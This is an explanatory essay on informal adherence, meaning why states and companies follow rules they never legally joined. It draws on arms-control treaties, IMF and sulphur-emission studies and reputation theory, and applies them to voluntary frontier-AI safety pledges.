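# Why states and firms follow AI safety norms they never formally joined

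## What it means to follow a rule without joining it

States and companies often follow rules that do not legally bind them. A government may keep to the limits of a treaty that it never ratified or that has expired. An AI company may run the safety tests in a voluntary pledge, whether or not it signed it. Arms control has produced cases like this since the 1960s. They make up much of what there is to study in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because no treaty limits what a company may build and many of the rules are promises.

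New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Six days after it expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep respecting those caps (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*), but "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits" (quoted in Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Washington had not formally answered an earlier Russian offer that both countries keep to the caps for a year. When asked at the Doha Forum in December 2026 about going back to the lapsed agreements, Lavrov doubted that this would be useful (Kommersant 2026, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным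 договорённостям с США*).

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the leaders of large US technology companies for lunch at the White House. That day he and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. The six came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should run internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were also at the lunch, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This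 is a start’*).

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave, whether or not it is written into law. An outsider to a rule is an actor that the rule does not legally bind, and a non-signer is an outsider that has not signed the treaty or pledge. Russia is now an outsider to New START, even though it signed and ratified the treaty. The six companies that signed the accord are also outsiders to it, since it has no legal force. Microsoft and Amazon differ from them only in being non-signers. Informal adherence means that an outsider acts in line with a rule at least partly because the rule exists. Microsoft may well have internal controls and auditors that it would have had without any accord, and those would not count as informal adherence.

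### How a state joins a treaty, and how it stops

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First a representative signs, which signals that the state intends to join. Later the state ratifies, formally consenting to be bound, in most countries after a vote in parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the voting senators must approve before the president can ratify. Ratification can come years after signing, or never. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede instead, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying. France and China acceded in 1992 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

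Even a ratified treaty binds nobody until it meets the condition its own text sets for entering into force. The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, once both had ratified it. Treaties among many states normally need a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, has the unusually demanding condition that 44 named states must all ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. Britain and France ratified it in 1998 and have done everything a state can do to join, but the ban still does not legally bind them.

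Treaties also end. New START had a ten-year term and a one-time option to extend it, which the two governments used in February 2021, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026). It could not be extended again, so it lapsed five years later. The ministry holds that the parties are "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations" under the treaty, as TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported. As for the obligations, this is ordinary treaty law, under which the duty to perform a treaty ends when the treaty does.

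Expiry differs from withdrawal, where one party leaves early, usually after giving notice, and from suspension, where a party stops performing some or all of its duties without leaving. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, refusing US inspections of its nuclear sites but, as Isachenkov notes, pledging to keep respecting the treaty's caps. So for the treaty's last three years, Russia was promising to respect the caps even though the treaty was not operating normally.

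### What a signature alone obliges a state to do

A state that signs and does not ratify still takes on a duty, though a thin one. The source is Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work. It obliges a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified owes the same while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that this is not "unduly delayed". (In the case of the test ban, lawyers could reasonably argue about whether thirty years is undue.)

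A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it owes far less than compliance. It need not file the reports, admit the inspectors or meet the deadlines that the treaty requires, but it may not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It is often unclear which acts would do that. A nuclear explosion would very plausibly defeat the purpose of a test ban, since it cannot be undone. It is much less clear whether building a few missiles too many would defeat the purpose of a missile cap, since the state could still scrap them before the cap applied.

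A state can also end this duty easily. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, in 2013. In 2019 it wrote to the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party, which is all that Article 18 requires.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is itself a treaty that a state can follow without joining. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, yet the State Department treats many of its provisions as customary international law, meaning unwritten law that arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

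### Legally binding, politically binding, voluntary

A commitment is legally binding on states when international law governs it. If one party breaks it, the others gain legal remedies, such as demanding reparation or, in serious cases, suspending their own obligations. A politically binding commitment is a promise that governments expect each other to keep but have deliberately left outside the law. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed on principles for security in Europe and recorded that the text was not eligible for registration as a treaty. Breaking such a promise can bring protest, mistrust or retaliation, but no legal claim. Governments often prefer this form because it is quick and rarely needs a vote in parliament. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the main early statement by governments on frontier AI, also took this form. In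 it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm.

Every treaty is voluntary in the sense that no state has to join. When people call an AI pledge voluntary, they usually mean that keeping it is also optional after signing, so a company can stop and nobody has a remedy under the pledge itself. Domestic law may still apply, for example if a regulator decides that a broken public promise deceived customers. Neither politically binding nor voluntary commitments therefore have legal force, but they differ in what the parties have told each other to expect. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", a phrase with no settled meaning in law. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino notes, and its text leaves open whether legislators should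 turn its steps into law later.

Although a president signed the accord, it is not a treaty, because private companies cannot join treaties. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states, though international organisations such as the UN can also conclude treaties. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 1952, when it rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession Iran had granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933 was also a treaty between the two governments. The court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

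Treaties apply to companies through the states that join them. Chemical manufacturers admit international inspectors because their governments joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and then passed laws that apply its rules to industry. An AI treaty would apply to AI developers in the same way. Until one does, they can choose whether to sign pledges.

### Four kinds of outsider

France refused to sign the NPT in 1968, but its representative told the UN General Assembly that France would behave exactly like the states that did. It joined 24 years later. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the White House accord either, though neither has made a declaration like France's. An actor can also sign one text but not a related one. Six weeks after the lunch, Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that France promoted, while Google and Meta, which had both signed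 the accord, did not. The Next Web reported this in November 2026, in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth".

A state can sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and the country has still not ratified it. The United States also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, and has not ratified it. That convention mostly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is only loosely related to frontier AI safety. Companies have no equivalent, because a pledge needs no ratification after a company signs it.

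States and firms sometimes pledge to follow a rule without being legally bound by it. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites, and more than thirty other states have since made the same promise. No treaty requires them to keep it. Most AI commitments are also pledges without legal force. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

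In arms control, the example of an expired treaty is New START. No AI treaty has expired yet, so the closest AI example is a domestic rule that a government withdrew. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer that kept reporting anyway would be following a rule that no longer bound it, roughly as Russia is with the New START caps.

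These descriptions can overlap. In February 2026, Russia was a former party to an expired treaty and had made a new pledge without legal force. But a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty is in a different legal position from the others, because Article 18 still imposes an obligation on it.

### The AI instruments

Five texts come up repeatedly in the AI cases. All of them were open to companies, and in each case signing was optional.

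| Date | Instrument | Who could join | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | Companies that the White House invited: seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | None |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Companies that develop or deploy frontier AI: 16 at first, a few more later | None |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that provide general-purpose AI models | None of its own, but the EU's AI Act binds providers in the EU market whether or not they sign |
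| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies that train or deploy frontier models, and their suppliers in practice: six signed | None |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Governments and companies: six countries and ten companies signed | None |

The lists of signers overlap heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five. Google signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed all but the accord. Meta signed both White House texts and the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU code.

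## Telling compliance apart from coincidence

Compliance means only that conduct matches a rule, whatever the actor's reasons. Kreps and Arend (2006), in *Why States Follow the Rules*, quote the lawyer Kal Raustiala, who calls it "a state of conformity or identity between an actor's behavior and specified rule". A country that owns no missiles, for example, complies with a limit on missiles. When an outsider complies, it may be adhering informally, or its compliance may be a coincidence, meaning that it would have done the same if nobody had written the rule.

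Outsiders can also follow one part of a rule and reject another. The United States refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, but a year later President Reagan announced that it would follow the provisions on navigation and overflight, though not those on deep seabed mining. Kreps and Arend therefore treat adherence as a spectrum that includes non-signers.

A rule is effective if it solves the problem that led people to write it, and actors can comply fully with an ineffective rule. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its members kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

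### The counterfactual test

A norm's effect on an actor is the difference between what the actor did and what it would have done without the norm. Suppose a norm limits each of three imaginary states to 100 missiles.

| State | Would have built without the norm | Built | Complies? | Depth of the rule for this state | Effect of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | Yes | 0 | None |
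| B | 200 | 100 | Yes | 100 | 100 fewer missiles |
| C | 200 | 120 | No | 100 | 80 fewer missiles |

A rule's depth is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise do. State A complies by coincidence, because it would have acted the same way without the rule. State C breaks the rule, but it has 80 fewer missiles than it would have had without the norm. Counting only breaches would rank A above C, even though the norm changed C's behavior and not A's.

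Nobody can observe what a state would have built without the norm, so researchers have to estimate it from what the state was doing before the norm existed, from the trend it was on, or from similar states that the norm does not reach. Comparing members with outsiders is especially awkward here because informal adherence means that norms do reach outsiders. To the extent that they do, the comparison understates the norm's effect.

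A government can also have two reasons for restraint, each sufficient by itself. For example, it may be unable to afford a weapon and also respect the ban on it. Without the ban it would still not build the weapon, so the test counts its restraint as coincidence, even if its officials cite the ban sincerely. The ban would affect its decision only if it could afford the weapon.

### What a high compliance rate proves

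Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, made the best-known case for expecting states to keep their agreements. They treat this tendency to comply as a working assumption because they think nobody could measure it. There is no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give several reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Officials have little time, and following an existing rule takes less effort than repeatedly reassessing it. Governments consent to the treaties that bind them, and years of negotiation shape how they see their own interests. Officials, like other people, also feel obliged to obey the law.

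Chayes and Chayes also argue that most breaches are not deliberate. Treaty language is often vague, some governments lack the staff or money to do what they promised, and economies take years to change. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported the required data. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the data without technical help. If most breaches are like this, threats achieve little, and clearer texts, technical help and more openness would achieve more.

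Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that other states rarely punish violations, but they reject the inference that punishment is unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member hears equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%, and in a rival district that has cut nothing. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

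The paper uses a simple game to show why the depth of an agreement should matter. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain from cheating while the other keeps its word, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs for some number of periods. With the payoffs assumed in the game, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation could sustain a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on those payoffs, but in general deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

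Agreements with little enforcement have tended to be shallow, requiring little that states would not have done anyway. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, the deeper commitments of the 1990s came with stronger enforcement, and a country that lost a dispute could no longer veto the ruling.

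Downs and colleagues admit that some arms treaties look deep and have no provision for enforcement. START, the 1991 predecessor of New START, cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and their warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues doubt that it was as deep as it seems, because the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards and Russia might have made the cuts anyway. That doubt is fair, but the same reasoning could dismiss almost any inconvenient case. Their argument does establish that high compliance does not by itself show that norms are strong. It does not establish that deep agreements always need punishment, since they say they cannot observe the payoffs that states face.

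The reasons Chayes and Chayes give for compliance also apply unevenly to outsiders. A government that signed a treaty without ratifying it probably helped negotiate the text and has officials who know it well. A company that had no part in drafting a pledge has not consented to anything, and the negotiations did not shape its interests.

### Do agreements change their members or select them?

Downs and colleagues focus on which agreements states write. A related problem is which states join them. If an agreement mostly attracts states that already meant to comply, members will behave better than non-members even if membership doesn't change any state's behavior. This is called screening, and researchers have studied it most closely in the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

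Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty obliges a country to let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other everyday transactions abroad. Members choose whether and when to accept the obligation, but they cannot formally take it back. The Fund does not directly reward those that accept or punish those that do not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that governments accept in order to convince investors that they will stay open, and then comply because breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation. Using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that countries that had accepted the obligation were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than those that had not.

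von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. In the raw figures, signers restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signers in 76%. But countries that went on to sign had changed their behaviour beforehand. The share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Any difference in health afterwards might come from the drug or from whatever made some people choose it.

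Her statistical model has one equation for the decision to sign and separate ones for the decision to restrict payments, for signers and for non-signers. In simplified form:

- propensity to sign = *wγ* + *μ*
- propensity to restrict = *xβ* + *ε*

Here *w* and *x* are measurable factors, such as economic growth, and *γ* and *β* are their weights. The terms *μ* and *ε* stand for everything else, including how committed a government is to open markets. That commitment makes signing more likely and restrictions less likely, so *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated. An ordinary regression would then attribute the commitment's effect to the signature. Von Stein estimated the correlation between *μ* and *ε* at −0.53 for signers and −0.34 for non-signers, though the second estimate was not statistically significant.

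With this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them. In the second year, the effect was almost zero, compared with 23 points in the uncorrected model.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed with von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both attract committed governments and hold them to their commitments when these become inconvenient. They also objected that von Stein had changed several things in the model at once, including how it handled time. When they removed only the correction for selection, the first-year estimate rose from about 10 percentage points to just 14. They then compared countries about to sign with the most similar cases among 1,634 six-year records of countries that were not signing, and found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signers. In the year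 after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

That estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's 13. Matching also removes only measured differences, and von Stein was worried about unmeasured ones. Simmons and Hopkins did add rough measures of political will, such as whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital. The dispute is unsettled, but even Simmons's original estimate of 27 points is only about half of the raw gap between signers and non-signers. In a later review of the field, Simmons concluded that almost all studies of treaty effects have serious problems of this kind and that the available remedies are highly imperfect.

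Von Stein found that countries within four years of accepting the IMF's Article VIII already behaved like signers, though they had no legal obligation to do so. She thinks they had liberalised for other reasons and that the Fund, which prefers countries to lift restrictions before they accept Article VIII, then encouraged them to sign. On Simmons and Hopkins's reading, some of them may have liberalised because they intended to sign, in which case the rule was already changing their conduct while they were outsiders. The data don't show which explanation is right.

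### Sulphur emissions and the Helsinki Protocol

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol can illustrate the counterfactual test with numbers. Its parties agreed to cut sulphur emissions, a main cause of acid rain, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Twenty-one states signed, but Britain, Poland and the United States did not.

By 1993 the parties together had cut their emissions by more than half, well beyond the target. Britain and Poland, which had not signed, also met the target with cuts of roughly a third, while the United States, another non-signer, cut its emissions by about 15%. The protocol's effect was a little over 15 percentage points if the parties would otherwise have matched Britain and Poland, but more than 35 if they would have matched the United States. The choice of comparison therefore more than doubles the estimate, and neither figure accounts for why some states joined and others did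 not.

France's record under the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions shows why a member's cuts may not be due to the treaty. French emissions fell by more than half between 1980 and 1985, largely because nuclear power stations replaced those burning oil and coal. France had therefore met the protocol's 1993 target by about the time it signed, so the protocol required no further cut. France's reduction still counts towards the members' impressive total.

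Several studies in the 1990s concluded that the protocol had reduced emissions. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that these studies had ignored that ratification was voluntary, so differences between members and non-members might reflect who chose to join. After controlling for this selection, they found that the parties had cut their emissions substantially but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. According to Isaksen (2018), two later studies also found no effect.

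Isaksen's paper disagrees with all three. Its LSE summary reports favourable results for the protocol and argues that the earlier studies tended to underestimate its effect. The summary also warns of emissions leakage, in which polluting production moves from members to non-members. Leakage raises non-members' emissions, so members look better by comparison. Informal adherence would have the opposite effect, because non-members that cut their emissions under the protocol's influence would make it look less effective than it was.

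Britain probably made most of its cut for reasons other than informal adherence to the protocol. British power companies were replacing coal with gas, heavy industry was shrinking, and from 1988 a European Community directive required Britain to cut emissions from large power stations. The protocol may have helped bring about that directive, but Britain's emissions alone are not enough to establish that.

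### Two hard examples

Suppose that a state gives up a weapon it never wanted. Something close to this happened with the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. Neither superpower had much use for them there, because missile submarines could hide and move. Their compliance was therefore mostly coincidence, at least in 1971. It need not remain so. If seabed weapons one day became cheap and attractive and the parties still did not build them, the same restraint would have become costly, and the treaty would be a plausible reason for it. (For the same reason, a shallow rule is not always a pointless one, as it may be easiest to agree on a ban before anybody wants the thing.)

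When an AI company tests its models because its customers demand it, whether this is coincidence or compliance depends on why the customers ask. If a bank wants evidence that a model will not leak its data, it would presumably want that without any pledge, and the testing only coincides with the norm. If the bank's purchasing department copied its questions from the Seoul commitments, the norm is changing the company's conduct through the bank. This counts as informal adherence even if nobody at the company has read the commitments.

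The kind of test a company runs also matters. Customers want reliability and security, but they have much less interest in paying for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm would fall mainly on other people. A safety norm is therefore likely to require companies to run tests of this kind that they would not otherwise run, so their conduct on these tests is most informative. Timing matters too. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments, which included a promise to test models before release. On testing, the pledge seems to have required little that OpenAI was not already doing. Scoring companies on how well they keep such commitments raises the same difficulty that von Stein faced with the IMF.

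### Signs of adherence

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, one has to look for indirect evidence.

Giving up something valuable is good evidence of compliance, because an actor rarely does so by coincidence. In 1985 President Reagan decided to dismantle a missile submarine to keep the United States within the limits of SALT II, which it had never ratified. The submarine was old, which makes the evidence weaker. Staying just inside a limit also suggests compliance. In September 2022, when the United States and Russia last exchanged full figures under New START, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed, but only 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 160 fewer than allowed. Probably only the warhead limit was holding Russia back. If Russia stays below both limits now that the treaty has expired, only its restraint on warheads will be much evidence that it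 still follows the old norm.

Conduct that changes when the norm changes is harder to explain as coincidence. If an actor reverses course soon after a rule appears, tightens or lapses, and nothing else important happened at the time, the rule is a likely cause. Large changes that come well before the rule, as with France's sulphur emissions, suggest that the rule was not the cause. But an actor may also move early because it expects the rule, which is why the IMF dispute remains open.

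Governments and companies often cite a norm to justify what they do. This alone is weak evidence that the norm influenced them, since an actor that would have complied anyway can cite it too. Reasoning that outsiders were never meant to see is stronger evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, while Congress insisted that tests respect the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked every proposed test against detailed internal rules. The rules were classified, so they cannot have been meant to impress the Soviet Union. They may still have been more a response to Congress than the result of any sense of obligation to the Soviet Union.

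Actors that hide a breach evidently expect to suffer consequences if others find out. Downs and colleagues report that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than Japan announced while the Washington Naval Treaty limited its fleet. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country. For years it claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Concealment shows that a norm affects what others expect, but it does not show that the norm restrained the actor, which broke the rule, though perhaps by less than it would have liked.

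Outsiders sometimes conceal what they do too, which is more surprising because they have no legal obligation to breach. Israel never signed the NPT and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The norm against acquiring them is one likely reason, though Israel also has reason to avoid provoking its neighbours and embarrassing its American ally. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes wrote that even the treaty's most stubborn non-parties had not openly tested nuclear weapons or acknowledged having them. (India had exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful.) In 1998 India and Pakistan both tested openly.

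## Reputation

A state or firm may follow a rule that nobody can enforce against it because it cares how others will expect it to behave afterwards. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, made the best-known version of this argument for states in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states pursue their own interests and have no particular wish to obey the law. They may still comply because the state they harm would stop cooperating or punish them, or because a breach would damage their reputation for reliability. Anyone who hears of a breach can react to it, including states it did not harm.

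The argument has four premises:

1. Others observe what an actor does.
2. They infer from this how it will behave in future.
3. They offer it more or less cooperation accordingly.
4. The actor values that cooperation enough to change its conduct.

### A worked case

If all four premises hold, an actor complies when

*c* < *p* × *L*

*c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that others notice a breach and trace it to the actor, and *L* is the value of the cooperation the actor would then lose. *L* has two parts. Others may trust the actor less because it broke a promise, and they may dislike or fear the conduct itself. An actor that promised nothing can suffer only the second loss. The numbers below are invented.

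| | Signer | Non-signer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that others see and attribute a breach | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss for the conduct | 12 | 12 |
| Loss for the broken promise | 15 | 0 |
| Expected loss from a breach | 13.5 | 6 |
| Complies? | Yes | No |

With these numbers, the promise changes behavior only for rules that cost between 6 and 13.5 to follow. Both actors would follow a cheaper rule, and neither would follow a more expensive one. Better detection can substitute for a promise, since the non-signer would also comply if the chance of discovery rose above about 83%. The signer would stop complying if that chance fell below about 37%.

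Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, similarly distinguishes a state's reputation for compliance from its reputation as a "good global citizen". A state can keep all its promises and still have a bad reputation for refusing to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Guzman's theory concerns reputation for compliance, so it explains the behavior of signers better than that of non-signers.

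An actor can make a promise without signing anything, as France did in its 1968 statement about the NPT. Concern for reputation may also lead actors to keep commitments that can no longer be enforced. In the 1840s several American states agreed to repay foreign creditors who could no longer sue them in federal courts, and the economist William English attributes this to the states' concern for their reputations. The lawyer Richard Parker suspected a similar motive when governments kept following an international programme on dolphin deaths in tuna fishing after suspending their formal participation.

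How much observers learn from compliance depends on how burdensome it is. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, supposes that observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the burden is below some level X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it is below a lower level, Y. When the burden is below Y, everyone expects compliance, so complying doesn't improve a state's reputation. Iceland, for example, would gain nothing by promising not to invade Lesotho. When the burden is above X, everyone expects a breach, so a state that neglects an environmental treaty during a civil war does little damage to its reputation. Conduct changes expectations only when the burden is between Y and X. An AI company that pledges to run tests it already runs therefore gains no reputation from complying.

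### How far a bad reputation spreads

The first premise often fails because information about compliance with many agreements is poor, and much of it comes from the states themselves. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, mention this but mainly dispute the second premise. They accept that observers learn from a breach but argue that the lesson is usually narrow. In their example, you hire a teenager to build a website and he fails. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is unreliable and drop your plan to let him look after your house. If he has worked for you for years, you conclude only that he can't program.

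On this view, states also have several reputations. A breach damages a state's reputation only in agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke. UN staff knew the United States as a country behind on its dues, NATO officials knew it as one that paid, and neither group cared much about the other's experience. The United States and its European allies could quarrel over banana imports while fighting a war together against Yugoslavia. Downs and Jones conclude that reputation best protects powerful states from being cheated. Most states value their ties with a large partner more than those with a small one, so the large partner learns little from seeing them cheat the small one.

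Guzman replied that separate reputations still give a state something to protect in each field. A state that keeps its trade agreements can make credible promises about trade, whatever its environmental record. His 2008 book compares the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, which spread but weaken with distance. Brewster doubts that even this weaker damage reliably spreads, because a breach in one field can improve expectations in another. If a Green government broke a trade agreement to protect the environment, others might trust it more on environmental treaties.

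Everyone in this dispute agrees that a breach brings some loss, but they disagree about its size, *L*. The signer in the worked case complies only if *L* is above 20, and its *L* is 27. It would stop complying if more than 7 of those 27 depended on partners who thought the breach irrelevant to them. For an AI agreement, other governments would presumably learn little from a government's record on trade, and more from its record on secret weapons programmes, which are tempting and hard to detect, as breaches of an AI agreement would be.

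The third premise is weakest where everyone benefits from wide membership. Brewster points out that expelling a state from a climate treaty or the NPT would hurt the states that expelled it. Sanctions on a state that breaks its word also do not necessarily reflect a loss of reputation. Downs and Jones argue that governments restricted trade with Iraq over weapons inspections to force it to change, not because they feared it would be a dishonest trading partner. Reputation should therefore work best where partners can refuse what the offender wants, such as loans or technology, with little harm to themselves.

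### Leaders who will not be there

Brewster mainly objects to the fourth premise. A state lasts indefinitely, but the government that decides whether to comply may have two years left, and it has little reason to care about costs that fall on its successors. Suppose half of the signer's loss of 27 would come after the current leader leaves office. If the leader ignores that half, the expected loss falls from 13.5 to 6.75, and the state breaks the rule. How heavily leaders discount future costs also varies over time. A US president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year in office than in an election year, and a dictator facing an uprising may hardly care about it.

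Political parties usually outlast their leaders and so look a little further ahead, but as Brewster notes, they also have to win the next election. Another reply is that the damage can come before a successor takes office, since a government can lose a loan or treaty it wants as soon as next year.

Elections also affect what observers infer. Brewster's example is the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, which many people thought had damaged the American reputation for respecting the Geneva Conventions. If observers blamed the Bush administration, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, repair would take several elections, and if they blamed the wartime powers the constitution gives any president, it might take much longer. Yet a leader has little reason to behave well if the country's reputation hardly changes. *Leaders Matter* reports two survey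 experiments in which reputations attached strongly to countries and moderately to leaders, which suggests that a new government inherits much of its predecessor's reputation.

Brewster also objects that the theory is too flexible. When the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of World Trade Organization rules, one could say that it had damaged its reputation in every field, or only in trade in politically sensitive goods. If one can choose *L* to fit the outcome, the inequality can explain any outcome. To test the inequality, one has to estimate *L* separately, from what partners offered or refused.

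### India and the nuclear and missile suppliers

Suppliers can easily refuse to sell nuclear fuel and technology, so India's dealings with them should fit the reputation argument. Supplier states coordinate their export rules through four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms. Chaurasiya (2024) describes the system as an arrangement among like-minded countries, which apply the shared guidelines through national controls. None of the guidelines is a treaty, so even members have no treaty obligation to follow them.

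India began with a bad reputation among suppliers. Its 1974 nuclear explosion, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, was the immediate reason for creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and in 1998 it openly tested nuclear weapons. The supplier groups restricted what it could buy.

In July 2005 India and the United States announced a deal, set out in the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005). India would follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), put its civilian nuclear facilities under international inspection, continue its moratorium on testing, and not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. Bush would ask Congress to change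 US law and would work with allies to change the international rules. In September 2008 the NSG agreed to let its members sell nuclear goods to India for inspected civilian facilities. India joined the MTCR in June 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement and Australia Group within the next two years, but it remains outside the NSG.

Indian leaders described the waiver as a reward for good conduct. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called it a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". ThePrint (2017) gives several reasons why India's approach changed after 1998, including its wish to be accepted as a responsible nuclear power, terrorism and the growing threat of proliferation. India's claim makes sense only if one treats its reputations on different issues separately, as Downs and Jones do, because it had a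 poor record on testing but had not sold the technology for making weapons.

But Singh had told parliament that India's commitments were "conditional upon, and reciprocal to" American ones (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament on his Visit*, 2005). A state that follows guidelines only if it receives something specific in return is trading, even if it also hopes to improve its reputation. The waiver began as an American draft, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the waiver, accused Washington of strong-arming six governments that had objected.

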